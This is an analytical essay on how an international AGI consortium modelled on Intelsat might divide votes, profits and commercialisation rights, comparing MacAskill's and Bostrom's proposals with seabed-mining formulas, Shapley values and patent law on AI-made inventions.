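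A substantive decision now needed either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The second route ended the guaranteed American veto, because a proposal could pass over the objections of the United States and two other governors if everyone else agreed. Small investors gained too, since five or more of them from one region could claim a joint seat on the board regardless of how little they had invested. Each state also had one vote in an assembly, but on general policy the assembly could mostly only make recommendations.

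The 40% cap applied only to votes. A member responsible for half of Intelsat's use would still have put in half the capital and received half the return. That return was modest, because the board had to set it close to the ordinary cost of borrowing, with an allowance for risk. Intelsat's members were sharing something like interest on a loan, so their behaviour is only weak evidence of how governments would behave if the shares were worth trillions of dollars.

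### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill adapted these rules in the note that Forethought published in January 2026. His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join, but it could invest under the name Chinese Taipei and might get cheaper equity in exchange for providing chip factories. China could also invest, but MacAskill does not propose it as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse.

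The equity would go to four groups:

- the United States would hold 52%;
- the other eight founders would hold 15% between them;
- countries in good standing, meaning outsiders that keep the consortium's conditions, would receive 10%, half of it in equal amounts per country and half by population;
- other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs.

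Members would receive profit in proportion to their investment, except that some countries would receive the reserved 10% of the equity without paying. The investors would therefore provide all of the capital for 90% of the equity. If they all pay the same price per share, the United States provides 52/90 of the capital, or about 58%, and gets 52% of the profit. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For a run of that size, the United States would contribute about $578 billion, and the other founders would contribute an average of $21 billion each.

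Only countries would have votes, and only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors. That could exclude New Zealand, a founder, which would probably end up well below 1% if the eight allies divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies. Intelsat let small members combine their quotas to get a seat, but MacAskill's draft treaty has no such provision.

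### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the contractor, setting constraints on the values that developers train into the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, passing commercial rights to a company, and amending the treaty.

The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, just over the two thirds needed for a major decision, so they could make one without anybody else only if practically all of them agreed. The United States would have a veto, because everyone else together has 48%. To pass a major decision, it would need another 14.7 points, or 31% of the votes it doesn't hold. The equivalent figure at the start of Intelsat in 1964 was 32%, so on paper MacAskill's balance of votes is almost the same.

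In the summary of his plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, so the United States would have to persuade at least five allies. The draft treaty attached to the same note doesn't include this second requirement. Under the draft, a rich non-founder that had bought 15% of the equity could supply the extra points the United States needs to amend the treaty, even if all eight allies objected. The omission may be an oversight, but the allies would need to correct it before signing.

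A second problem is that the real voting percentages depend on who buys the 23%, because companies can buy equity but can't vote. They also depend on whether countries in good standing can vote with their reserved 10%. The draft is unclear about this because it makes votes proportional to equity but promises influence over decisions only to members. The table gives the American share of the votes that countries could cast.

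| Who holds the 23% | US share if the reserved 10% carries votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries hold half, companies half | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies hold all of it, or nobody has bought any yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the bottom row, the United States alone has more than two thirds of the votes. The consortium would start in that row, because on the first day nobody has bought any of the 23%. The United States could then choose the contractor and set the constraints on the AI's values before any other investor arrived. In Intelsat, the United States cared most about early decisions like these.

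Better drafting could fix this, either by requiring two thirds of all equity and counting unsold and voteless shares as abstentions, or by putting the founders' consent rule into the treaty. The second option seems better because, under the first, any ally with more than a third of a percentage point could block every major decision until other countries bought shares or used reserved votes.

### Letting anyone buy shares

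*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which companies develop AGI and people and governments everywhere, including those of rival powers, can buy shares in them. Nick Bostrom's example is "AGI Corp", a publicly traded company that is probably American. Ownership might be limited to 20% for any one country. Shares might come in three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, all with a right to profit. Anyone could buy the first class. The other two might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and some of the 1,000-vote shares might go to the founders. The host government would regulate the company and could halt unsafe work, but would promise not to nationalise it or tax its profits away. The model also works with several competing companies.

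Foreign investors can already buy shares in Anthropic, which give them a claim on profit but very little control. The company began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. It received about $79 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale alongside it (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). The public has one vote per share, while seven people, including the chief executive, hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Business Standard also reported plans for another class of stock that would give employees tie-breaking votes on some issues (2026, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*).

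One objection to open investment is that it favours people who already have capital. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but points out that if the American government nationalised AGI, 95.8% of the world's population would own none of it. Under open investment, governments, pension funds and charities could at least buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them.

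Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The coefficient is 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally and nobody else owns. (When a fraction *p* of the population holds everything in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, and Americans are 4.2% of the world.) Open investment is therefore less unequal than nationalisation, and Bostrom adds that taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

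But open investment compares less favourably with MacAskill's consortium than with nationalisation. A rough calculation gives the consortium a coefficient of around 0.85, lower than for open investment, largely because of the reserved 10%. This assumes that each government in the consortium spreads its profits evenly among its citizens, the same generous assumption that Bostrom makes about the United States. It also assumes that every other country stays in good standing and that the buyers of the 23% resemble shareholders in general. Countries that receive part of the 10% pay nothing for it, whereas an Anthropic share would cost somebody living on $3 a day nearly a month's income, and its price already includes the profits that investors expect. Charities could buy shares for the poor, but Bostrom's model doesn't require them to.

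*Open global investment comparisons and critique* summarises a different complaint, from the writer Wei Dai, that open investment would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies for having increased the risk to everyone. Bostrom answers that these people acted under the existing rules, that it might be bad to punish them financially after the fact, and that governments could still raise taxes on the largest fortunes as long as the rates don't approach 100%. This is a reasonable argument against confiscation. It is a weaker answer to people who bore the risk without consenting to it, because their claim doesn't depend on whether the investors broke any rules. A high tax might satisfy them if it paid for something abroad, but it wouldn't if the American government spent the money at home.

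Bostrom's better arguments against an Intelsat for AGI are practical. A company needs no new treaty and little public money. Its foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate them if it takes their property. A treaty is less secure because Congress can override it by passing a later law. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States has frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises. A right to compensation would protect the value of a share but not the influence that came with it. He also gives one clear reason for other countries to prefer a consortium. The taxes on an American company's profits go mainly to the United States, whereas members of a consortium could receive their profits untaxed.

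### Does the United States need a majority?

MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unjust to most of the world's population". The nine countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. He defends the arrangement as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. He argues that the United States already dominates AI and would not agree to less influence than this. If talks failed, it would probably dominate AGI anyway, and other countries would have no votes.

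For an ally, this is a strong argument, since a 2% stake and a say in major decisions are a lot better than nothing. It is harder to tell whether 52% is the least the United States would accept. With Intelsat, the United States could have gone ahead alone, but it first accepted limits on a 61% share and later agreed to a 40% cap. According to Forethought, it also depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, chiefly for chips and chip-making equipment. MacAskill lists threats the allies could make, such as withholding that equipment, selling it to China, or building a rival project. All this suggests that they could hold out for better terms than he proposes.

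Other differences make an American concession less likely. AGI matters more to the military than communications satellites did, and the Cold War contest for the goodwill of poor countries is over. Sharing the cost is the first reason MacAskill gives for the United States to join, but American companies have become very good at raising money. Anthropic raised about $105 billion from share sales in November and gave the buyers almost no control in return. All eight allies together would contribute roughly $167 billion to a trillion-dollar training run. Chips and talent are probably worth more to the United States than the allies' cash. MacAskill says in a Forethought footnote that he has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be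 enough to make AI safe.

Even if 52% is the smallest share the United States would accept, that would justify an ally in accepting the division, but not the United States in demanding it. An American negotiator can't show Nigeria that the division is fair by saying that the United States would reject any other.

MacAskill's plan also calls for permanent rules later, but these may not limit the damage, because the allies could easily be in a weaker position after AGI than before it. Intelsat's members could expect the American lead to shrink while they waited. Members of an AGI consortium, by contrast, would have stopped training their own frontier models, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. The draft treaty sets a deadline for the permanent rules but, unlike the 1964 treaty, attaches no conditions to them. It also has no provision for what happens if the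 talks fail. A government that signs should therefore assume that the initial percentages may become permanent.

The case for an American majority is also mainly about control, and votes and profit can be divided differently. Intelsat separated the two in 1971, and Anthropic's founders have a majority of the votes without needing to own a majority of the company. The United States could keep 52% of the votes and take, say, 35% of the profit. It would object that it had paid 58% of the cost. The consortium could meet that objection by first repaying every investor with a fair return, much as Intelsat did, and then dividing the rest by a different rule.

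## The same profit divided by different formulas

Suppose a consortium makes a $1 trillion profit in one year and pays it all out. Under the Intelsat for AGI plan, the United States receives $520 billion for its 52%, the other eight founders share $150 billion, and whoever bought the 23% offered for sale gets $230 billion. The remaining $100 billion is the reserve for countries in good standing.

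If 190 countries qualify, each receives about $263 million from the half of the reserve that they share equally. The half that goes by population comes to about $6 per person, based on the world population of 8.3 billion in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The draft treaty gives members everything it gives non-members in good standing, so the United States also collects from the reserve.

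Worldometer puts the 2026 population of the United States at 349 million and India's at 1.48 billion. The American government would receive about $1,500 per resident. India, if it bought no equity, would receive $9.2 billion, or $6.20 per resident. Tuvalu would receive $263 million. That is $28,100 per resident using the population of 9,362 in Statistics Times' *Population of Tuvalu* (2026), or about $26,300 using the figure of 10,000 in the Asian Development Bank's *Key Indicators for Asia and the Pacific 2025* (2025). Both amounts are about three times the country's average annual income.

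These are payouts before subtracting the capital invested, about 58% of which would have come from the United States. India could also buy in. At the founders' price, 5% of a trillion-dollar project would cost about $56 billion, or 1.4% of India's national income, and would bring in $50 billion a year at this level of profit. But India would have to risk the money before anybody knew whether there would be a profit.

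Three simpler rules would divide the whole trillion equally per person, equally per country, or in a way that favours poor countries. The third has a worked-out model in seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, has to share the proceeds for the benefit of all humanity. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020) starts from a formula that weights each country's population by the inverse of its income:

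*Sᵢ* = (*Pᵢ* / *Gᵢ*) ÷ Σ(*Pⱼ* / *Gⱼ*)

Here *Sᵢ* is country *i*'s share, *Pᵢ* its population and *Gᵢ* its average income, and the sum runs over all the countries. If two countries have the same population and one has half the average income of the other, the poorer one gets twice as much.

The table shows how each rule would divide the trillion, with the amount per resident in brackets. It uses UN population projections and the latest World Bank income figures. The last two rows are approximate.

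| Rule | United States | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | $522bn ($1,500) | $9.2bn ($6.20) | $263m ($28,100) |
| Equal per person | $42bn ($120) | $178bn ($120) | $1.1m ($120) |
| Equal per country | $5.3bn ($15) | $5.3bn ($3.60) | $5.3bn ($562,000) |
| Inverse income | $1.4bn ($4) | $190bn ($130) | $0.4m ($40) |
| Square root of the inverse-income weight | $4.5bn ($13) | $53bn ($36) | $75m ($8,000) |

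Moving from the first rule to the second would cost the United States $480 billion a year, so it would probably fight hard over the formula. India gains enormously from the same change, but only a little more from the inverse-income rule. Although Indians are poor by American standards, well over a billion people live in countries a good deal poorer than India, and that rule favours them.

Dividing by inverse income favours the very poorest too much when the sum is this large. Burundi's average income is about $240 a year, and each Burundian would get around $1,470. That would move Burundi from the bottom of the world income table to above about thirty countries that are now richer, including Ethiopia and Nigeria. This couldn't happen with the $500 million payout in the Seabed Authority's example, and it wouldn't happen with the $100 billion reserve, which would give Burundians about $147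 each and leave them at the bottom. So inverse income seems a reasonable way to divide the reserve, where it would roughly double India's payment, but a poor way to divide the whole profit.

### Floors, ceilings and brackets

When the Seabed Authority's consultants applied the formula to its 167 member states, one state, presumably India, got 30.8% of the money, while the smallest share was less than 0.00001%. The Authority's finance committee was uneasy about this, and the 2020 report offers two fixes.

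One adjustment to the formulas is a floor of 0.001% and a ceiling of 16.31% on each country's share. The report takes both from the dues that states pay to international bodies, so that the limits on what a state can receive resemble the limits on what it has to contribute. If a trillion dollars were divided under the inverse-income rule, the floor would raise Tuvalu's payment from $0.4 million to $10 million, which would cost the other countries almost nothing. The ceiling applies to a country's total, so it penalises large populations. It would cut India's payment from $190 billion to $163 billion, leaving $110 for each Indian. That is less than under an equal split per person, even though the formula was meant to favour poor countries.

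The other fix is to take the square root of every country's weight before working out the shares, as in the last row of the table. The report ranks this version as the most equitable of the three on every measure of inequality it uses. But those measures compare states and ignore how many people live in them. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable sharing of financial and other benefits from deep seabed mining*, an online calculator for the same formulas, acknowledges this. With the square root, each Tuvaluan gets more than 200 times as much as each Indian. If states hold the money in trust for their citizens, the report's ranking is weak evidence that this version is fair.

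Squaring the income term would make the formula steeper. The Authority's consultants found that more states lose than gain from this change, because a handful of very poor countries gain so much. If $1 trillion were divided this way, India's payment would fall to roughly $74 billion, while Burundi would get about $6,600 per person, or 27 times its average income. Setting a floor under incomes, rather than under payments, avoids such absurd results. If the consortium started with the poorest country and worked upwards, $1 trillion would bring every country's average income to at least roughly $1,750. The countries receiving money would have about 1.5 billion people in total, and India would get nothing.

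Tuvalu's $28,100 per person, which looks like the most obvious flaw in the Intelsat for AGI plan, has very little effect on what other countries receive. About twenty countries are small enough to get more than $1,000 per resident from the reserve. Capping their payments at that amount would free about $3.4 billion, or 40 cents for each person in the world. A negotiator for India would do far better to ask for a larger reserve.

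The consortium could share its profit through progressive brackets, which work like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice. Suppose it owes a common fund nothing on the first $100 billion, 10% of the next $400 billion, and 30% of everything above that. On a profit of $1 trillion it pays $40 billion plus $150 billion, or 19%. On $100 billion it pays nothing, and on $10 trillion it pays 28.9%, about $350 for every person alive. The Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies, also uses brackets. Investors should find this easier to accept than a flat 19%, since they give up most when they have already done extremely well. But brackets make the timing of profits matter. Two years at $1 trillion bring the fund $380 billion, while one year at nothing followed by one at $2 trillion brings it $490 billion, so the managers would have a reason to spread profits out.

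All of these rules divide only the money that reaches the consortium's account. According to Bombaka and Tippet's *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, which Greenpeace International commissioned, the proposed rules for seabed mining would return virtually nothing to developing countries, and most of the value would go to a few private corporations. If an AGI contractor kept 90% of the profit, every figure in the table would shrink by 90%.

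### What each member adds

None of the formulas so far depends on how much the project needs a particular country. Game theorists have a standard way of bringing this in. Suppose there are three possible members, A, B and C, and each group of them could earn the following:

- A alone makes 40, while B alone and C alone make nothing.
- A and B together make 80, A and C make 60, and B and C make nothing.
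- All three together make 100.

A might be a country with a leading AI industry, B one that makes essential machines, and C one with cheap electricity.

If the three join one at a time and each gets whatever profit it adds, their shares depend on the order. If the order is A, B, C, then A adds 40, B adds 40 and C adds 20. If the order is C, B, A, the first two add nothing and A adds the full 100. Since there is no reason to favor any order, the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages what each one adds over all six orders. This gives 70 to A, 20 to B and 10 to C.

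*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) describes a second method that gives the same numbers and makes the logic clearer. A keeps the 40 it makes alone. A and B together make 40 more than they do separately, and they split that equally, 20 each. A and C together make 20 more than they do separately, and they take 10 each. These amounts add up to the full 100 because, in this example, the three together create nothing beyond what the pairs create.

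The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. It pays out the whole profit. Members that contribute in the same way get the same amount, and a member that never adds anything gets nothing. If the members run two projects, each member's share of the combined profit is the sum of its shares from the two. When one country's money and another's machines are both essential to a project worth 100, the rule gives each country 50.

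Economists have used the Shapley rule for coalitions of countries. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models regions that cut emissions together and uses the rule to divide their joint gains, recalculating the shares whenever the climate passes a tipping point.

### Who would leave

A division that is fair by some standard can still fail because a few members would make more on their own. The core is the set of divisions in which no member or group of members could make more by leaving than it gets by staying.

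An equal split of the 100 isn't in the core, because A would get 33 and can make 40 alone. A division is in the core if B gets between 0 and 40, C between 0 and 20, and A the rest. If C got 25, A and B would share 75, but they could make 80 without C. The Shapley division of 70, 20 and 10 is exactly in the middle of the core. A Shapley division is always in the core when members add at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, which is true here but not in general.

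Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose any two of the three could make 90 without the third. Each pair would need at least 90 to stay, which requires 135 in total, but there is only 100, so some pair can always do better by leaving. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which is about paying the people whose work goes into AI-generated content, handles such cases with the "least core", the division that makes the largest gain from leaving as small as possible. In the example this is an equal split, and any pair would still gain about 23 by leaving. A consortium of three blocs that could replace one another would need something other than a good formula to hold it together, such as a penalty for leaving.

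The core can also leave members that have substitutes with nothing. Suppose A needs either B or C to make 100, and nobody can make anything without A. Then A gets everything, because if B asks for 5, A can turn to C, who would accept 4, and so on down to zero. The Shapley value gives A about 67 and the other two about 17 each. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) finds the same contrast in agreements between countries. The core gives everything to the indispensable countries, while the Shapley value also rewards those that are sometimes decisive. Kazakhstan, for instance, accounts for 0.3% of the value of the package of agreements but has a Shapley share of 3.7%.

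An allocation in the core gives nothing to an outsider who adds nothing, because A, B and C could agree to stop paying and keep the 100. *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) has an example in which two players make 1 together and a third adds nothing. Even a compromise that is three quarters Shapley value and one quarter equal division leaves the pair with only 11/12, so they would gain by dropping the third.

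A treaty can change this by making the payment a condition of the project, so that members can escape it only by breaking away in a smaller group. In the toy case, outsiders can then receive at most 20, because A and B can make 80 by themselves and would have a reason to leave if the members had less than that to share. If outsiders receive the full 20, C has to work for nothing. If A, B and C instead each gave up the same fraction of their 70, 20 and 10, A and B would have a reason to leave once outsiders received more than about 11.

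So outsiders can get no more than the difference between what the whole consortium makes and what its best breakaway group could make. An AGI consortium's 10% reserve therefore looks safe if every breakaway group would lose a quarter of the profit, but precarious if the United States and two allies could make 97% of it. The members could enlarge the difference by making anyone who leaves lose more. The Forethought draft does some of this, since only members may buy frontier chips.

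### What the toy case leaves out

The model assumes that everyone knows the numbers, but nobody can observe what the United States would have earned without Dutch machines, and each government has a reason to exaggerate what it could do alone. Honest overestimates cause the same problem. If A believes it would make 75 alone, it will refuse 70, even if everyone else is sure the true figure is 40.

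The Shapley calculation also assumes that members who leave do nothing to harm the others. But B might threaten to sell its machines to A's rival, which would cut what A could make alone from 40 to 10. The Shapley shares would then be 60, 25 and 15. B and C would each gain 5, though only B made the threat. Because threats can change the shares, every member has a reason to look for new ones.

For AGI, the most serious omission is probably who holds power after the project succeeds. B's machines are valuable before the AI model exists. Suppose that once it does, A has the weights and the data centres and can make the whole 100 alone. Recalculating the shares then gives A 100 and the others nothing, and the core gives the same result. A climate coalition can reasonably recalculate as conditions change, but B and C should insist on fixing their shares beforehand and keeping some means of holding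 A to them. Forethought's proposal includes kill switches in the data centres that the leaders of every founding member can use, and encrypted weights that need two thirds of the founders to unlock. In this example, such measures would limit what A could earn alone after the project succeeds.

Finally, the Shapley value gives nothing to people who have nothing to bargain with. This is one of the four conditions that define it, so it isn't evidence of what those people deserve. The calculation leaves out need, equal standing and exposure to risk. Some outsiders would still get a share, because a country that could steal the weights or start a rival project adds value by not doing so. Forethought wants non-members to benefit partly for this reason. But a rule that rewards restraint gives the most to the countries that could do the most damage, so Russia might get a lot while Malawi would get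 almost nothing.

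## Who may sell the technology

All these formulas divide the profit that reaches the consortium. How much reaches it depends on who holds the commercialisation right, which is the legal right to sell the technology or products and services made with it.

### What there is to sell

A successful consortium would have five things to sell: the weights, API service, training know-how, products built on the model, and inventions the AGI makes. They needn't all have the same owner.

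Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because a training process, not a person, produces the numbers. Their owner therefore relies mainly on contracts and trade secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that housing an AI system takes far more modest infrastructure than creating one, so a buyer or a thief wouldn't need data centres on the consortium's scale.

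With API service, the model's weights stay in the data centres where it runs. The seller is whoever controls those data centres and has permission to run the model on them. A customer can still train an imitation on the model's answers. Ho and colleagues note that developers may restrict access to prevent this, which can rule out socially valuable uses that need deeper access to the model.

Training know-how includes code, methods for preparing data, and knowledge of what went wrong in earlier work. Much of it is in the heads of the contractor's engineers, so the consortium could own every document and still need the same company to train its next model. If the contractor brought its own techniques to the project, the consortium also needs a licence to use them that remains valid if it changes contractors. Know-how is probably the most dangerous thing on the list to sell, because it helps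 the buyer build a rival.

Products such as a tutoring service or an accounting program normally belong to whoever builds them. The consortium could claim part of the revenue in its terms of service, but the more it claims, the less reason other firms have to build such products.

### Inventions made by the AGI

A patent lets an inventor, or the employer to whom the inventor has assigned the rights, stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. Almost everywhere, the inventor has to be human. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this with applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a survey by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, shows that he has lost repeatedly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that only a natural person can be an inventor, an Israeli court reached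 the same result in December 2025, and Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in March 2026. South Africa did grant a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't formally examine applications, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*.

Most inventions involve people as well as machines, so the harder question is how much a person must do to count as an inventor. In American law, an inventor is someone who conceives the invention, meaning they form a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the US patent office's current instructions to its examiners, treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. The person using the tool must have had a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan.

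A chemist who uses AI to check a molecule of her own design can meet this test. A consortium probably can't if it tells its AGI to find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease and gets back a molecule with instructions for making it, because the people contributed only the goal. WIPO describes a scale from inventions made by humans alone to inventions made by AI alone. In a passage from 2023, it calls inventions made by AI alone inconceivable for the time being, but they would be routine for an AGI consortium.

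The consortium might still obtain a patent, because the US patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, but the patent would be vulnerable if somebody challenged it. In April 2026 a US appeals court held, in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if the owner can't correct the error. The owner in that case had left out a co-inventor and could no longer find them. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) explains that a patent on something AI conceived alone would be in a worse position, because the law recognises no inventor whom the owner could add. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes a less clear case, in which the records show plenty of human activity but not which person had the idea. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an alert from the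 law firm Nixon Peabody, warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims to which people did contribute.

The rules differ between countries and could change. Germany requires only that a person's contribution substantially influenced the overall success, so the same drug might have a valid patent there and an invalid one in the United States. The American guidance doesn't bind the courts, and Rich and Borella (2025) attribute its latest revision to a new administration rather than a change in the underlying law.

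If the law stays roughly as it is, the value of an AGI's invention will depend heavily on whether rivals can copy it from the finished product. The consortium can keep a manufacturing process secret inside a factory for decades, but chemists can work out a drug's structure from the pills they buy. Without a valid patent, other companies could make the drug as soon as regulators allowed it. That would help patients in poor countries, although somebody would still have to pay for the clinical trials. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that doubt about who invented something should lower the price of AI-assisted inventions. Governments that expect patent income from a consortium should apply the same discount.

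The scholars WIPO surveys disagree about whether the law should recognise AI inventors. Some say it should, because patents would reward the people who invest in AI. Others would leave AI-made inventions in the public domain and rely on the advantage of being first to market. They worry that a flood of patents would make it expensive to build on earlier inventions. The public-domain view looks stronger for a consortium than for a private firm, since taxpayers have already funded the work. Patents on everything an AGI conceived would also give one organisation control over new technology in every industry.

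Members can assign ownership of inventions by treaty, as the founding agreement of the ITER fusion project does, instead of waiting for patent law to settle the question. One sensible rule would let all members use the inventions that the consortium makes for itself and let API customers keep what they make. Without a rule, governments will probably try to keep discoveries at home. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects states to increasingly treat discoveries as strategic assets, citing Canadian computing programmes that aim to retain the intellectual property and economic value of AI-driven discoveries. A state that hosts half the consortium's data centres could similarly claim half the consortium's discoveries.

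### Six ways to assign the right to sell

The table compares six arrangements. Real agreements could combine them.

| Arrangement | Who earns the profit | Who sets prices | Incentive to invest | Security of the weights | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium sells directly | Members | The consortium's board | Good for members, uncertain for firms that depend on the board | Strong, with one holder | Members with the most votes |
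| Contractor has an exclusive licence | Mostly the contractor | The contractor | Strong for the contractor, weak for its customers | Fairly strong, with one company | The contractor |
| Many firms have equal, non-exclusive licences | The consortium if royalties are high, customers if they are low | Competition, on top of the royalty | Moderate, and best for firms with good products | Weak if firms hold copies, strong if the consortium hosts the model | Nobody in particular |
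| Each member names a national operator | Operators or their governments | Operators or their governments | Strong in protected home markets | Weaker with each extra copy | Member governments |
| Open release | Cloud companies and product makers | Nobody, for the model itself | Weak for funders, good for product makers | None | Whoever has the most computing power |
| Rights split by field or expire | Licensees at first, then a wider group | Licensees until expiry | Strong where products are costly to develop | Depends on who hosts the model | Licensees, for a time |

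Direct sale is the simplest arrangement to account for. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan by the think tank CFG for a European public laboratory, would use it for the most dangerous models. The laboratory would begin by releasing models openly. When that became too risky, it would license weights to qualified firms in return for funding. At the highest level of risk, a product team inside the laboratory would sell access itself. AGI would very likely fall into this last category. CFG puts the cost of the first three years at €30–35 billion and treats licensing as a supplement to public money. But it thinks direct sales could eventually earn more than the programme needs, leaving a surplus to share among member countries.

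The usual worry about direct sale is that public bodies are slow and make poor products, but a more serious one is that the board would decide which companies and countries could buy the most useful technology in the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state or group of states could capture an international monopoly and exclude others from its benefits.

If the consortium sold an exclusive licence, it wouldn't need a public sales force. In principle it could auction the licence and collect most of the future profit in advance. But bidders who can't tell whether AGI will earn $100 billion or $10 trillion will bid cautiously, and perhaps only three companies could bid. The company that built the model would also know its value best, so the others would have reason to fear that outbidding it meant paying too much.

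Giving many sellers equal non-exclusive licences doesn't guarantee low prices, because the price also depends on the royalty. Suppose a task costs 10 to run and licensees pay the consortium a royalty of 40. Competition pushes the price down towards 50, so the consortium earns the monopoly profit even though it sells nothing to the public. With a royalty of 5, the price falls towards 15 and customers get most of the gain.

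Allowing more firms to sell the technology can also mean more copies of the model's weights, which makes theft more likely. If each holder has an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, twenty holders face a 33% chance of at least one theft that year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an emerging agreement that security should increase with a model's capabilities, and few firms could meet the standard that AGI would require. The consortium can avoid most of this problem by running the model on its own servers and licensing firms to build on it. The firms lose some freedom to modify the model, and they have to trust the consortium not to cut them off.

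National operators would suit governments that want a guaranteed supply. COMSAT, which represented the United States in Intelsat, is a rough precedent, but an online service can cross a border much more easily than a telephone exchange can. If operators may sell abroad, the one with the cheapest electricity and the most chips will probably take much of the market. If they may sell only at home, each has a monopoly there, and a government that controls its operator can reward friendly companies or monitor its critics' queries. If nine founding members each held a copy of the weights, the assumed risk of theft would be about 17% a year.

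Open release gives everyone the model, but not the means to run it at scale. The United States has around three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so it would be best placed to profit from a free model. Funders would have to recover their money through taxes or wider economic growth. Open release has a legal advantage in Europe, where research organisations may copy protected works for text and data mining. Open Future's *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models* argues that these organisations can train models this way and release them openly, provided they refrain from commercial exploitation. A consortium that relied on this exception and then sold its model could face copyright claims.

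Splitting commercial rights by field, with one company getting medicine and another energy, would be hard to police because the same model serves all the fields. A protein-design service licensed for medicine could also produce enzymes for washing powder. Exclusive licences could instead have expiry dates, but they would need to expire while the model is still close to the frontier. If better models arrive every year, a five-year exclusive licence to one model lasts longer than the model is worth having, so no other company can sell it while it is still useful.

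### Do firms need exclusive rights?

The case for an exclusive licence usually rests on investment:

1. Turning AGI into useful products will require large investments.
2. Companies invest only if they expect to recover their money with a profit.
3. They can't expect this if their competitors can use the same AGI.
4. So without exclusive rights, many useful products won't appear.

The first premise is true of only some products. A new drug needs trials on human patients, which take years however skilled the chemist is. A bookkeeping service is mostly software, which AGI would write. As the technology improves, products like this cost less to build, and the need for exclusivity falls too.

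The second premise is reasonable for companies, but hospitals, universities and governments also build things, and they may be satisfied with a service that works.

The third premise is the weakest. Airlines buy the same aircraft as their competitors and still invest in routes. Software companies build on models that their rivals can use through the same API. They can make money from a better design, a good reputation or a head start, and copyright protects the code they write. AI developers invest heavily while competing with one another, and investors bought Anthropic's shares in November even though it has no exclusive right to sell advanced AI. Anthropic does have exclusive control of its own weights, but that supports giving a company exclusive rights to what it paid to develop, and governments would have paid to develop the consortium's technology.

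Still, the third premise will sometimes hold. Suppose a product costs 100 to develop. After running costs, a single seller would earn 300 from it, but two competing sellers would earn only 80 each. A firm that expects a rival won't build it. Either an exclusive right to sell that one product or a grant of slightly more than 20 to each firm would solve the problem. The grants would cost the consortium a little over 40, whereas exclusivity would give one firm a profit of 200, mostly at its customers' expense. With grants, however, both firms spend 100 developing much the same thing, and officials may misjudge which products need help. Neither remedy requires giving one company exclusive rights to the AGI itself.

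Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that intellectual property law has well-documented failures in serving its social function. Public funding further weakens the case for exclusive rights, which normally let a company recover the costs of inventing a product and bringing it to market. If governments have spent $1 trillion to train the model, they have already paid for the invention. A company that then spends $20 billion on products deserves a return on that $20 billion. With a monopoly on AGI, it could earn a return on the whole trillion, and taxpayers would pay once for the training and again through higher prices.

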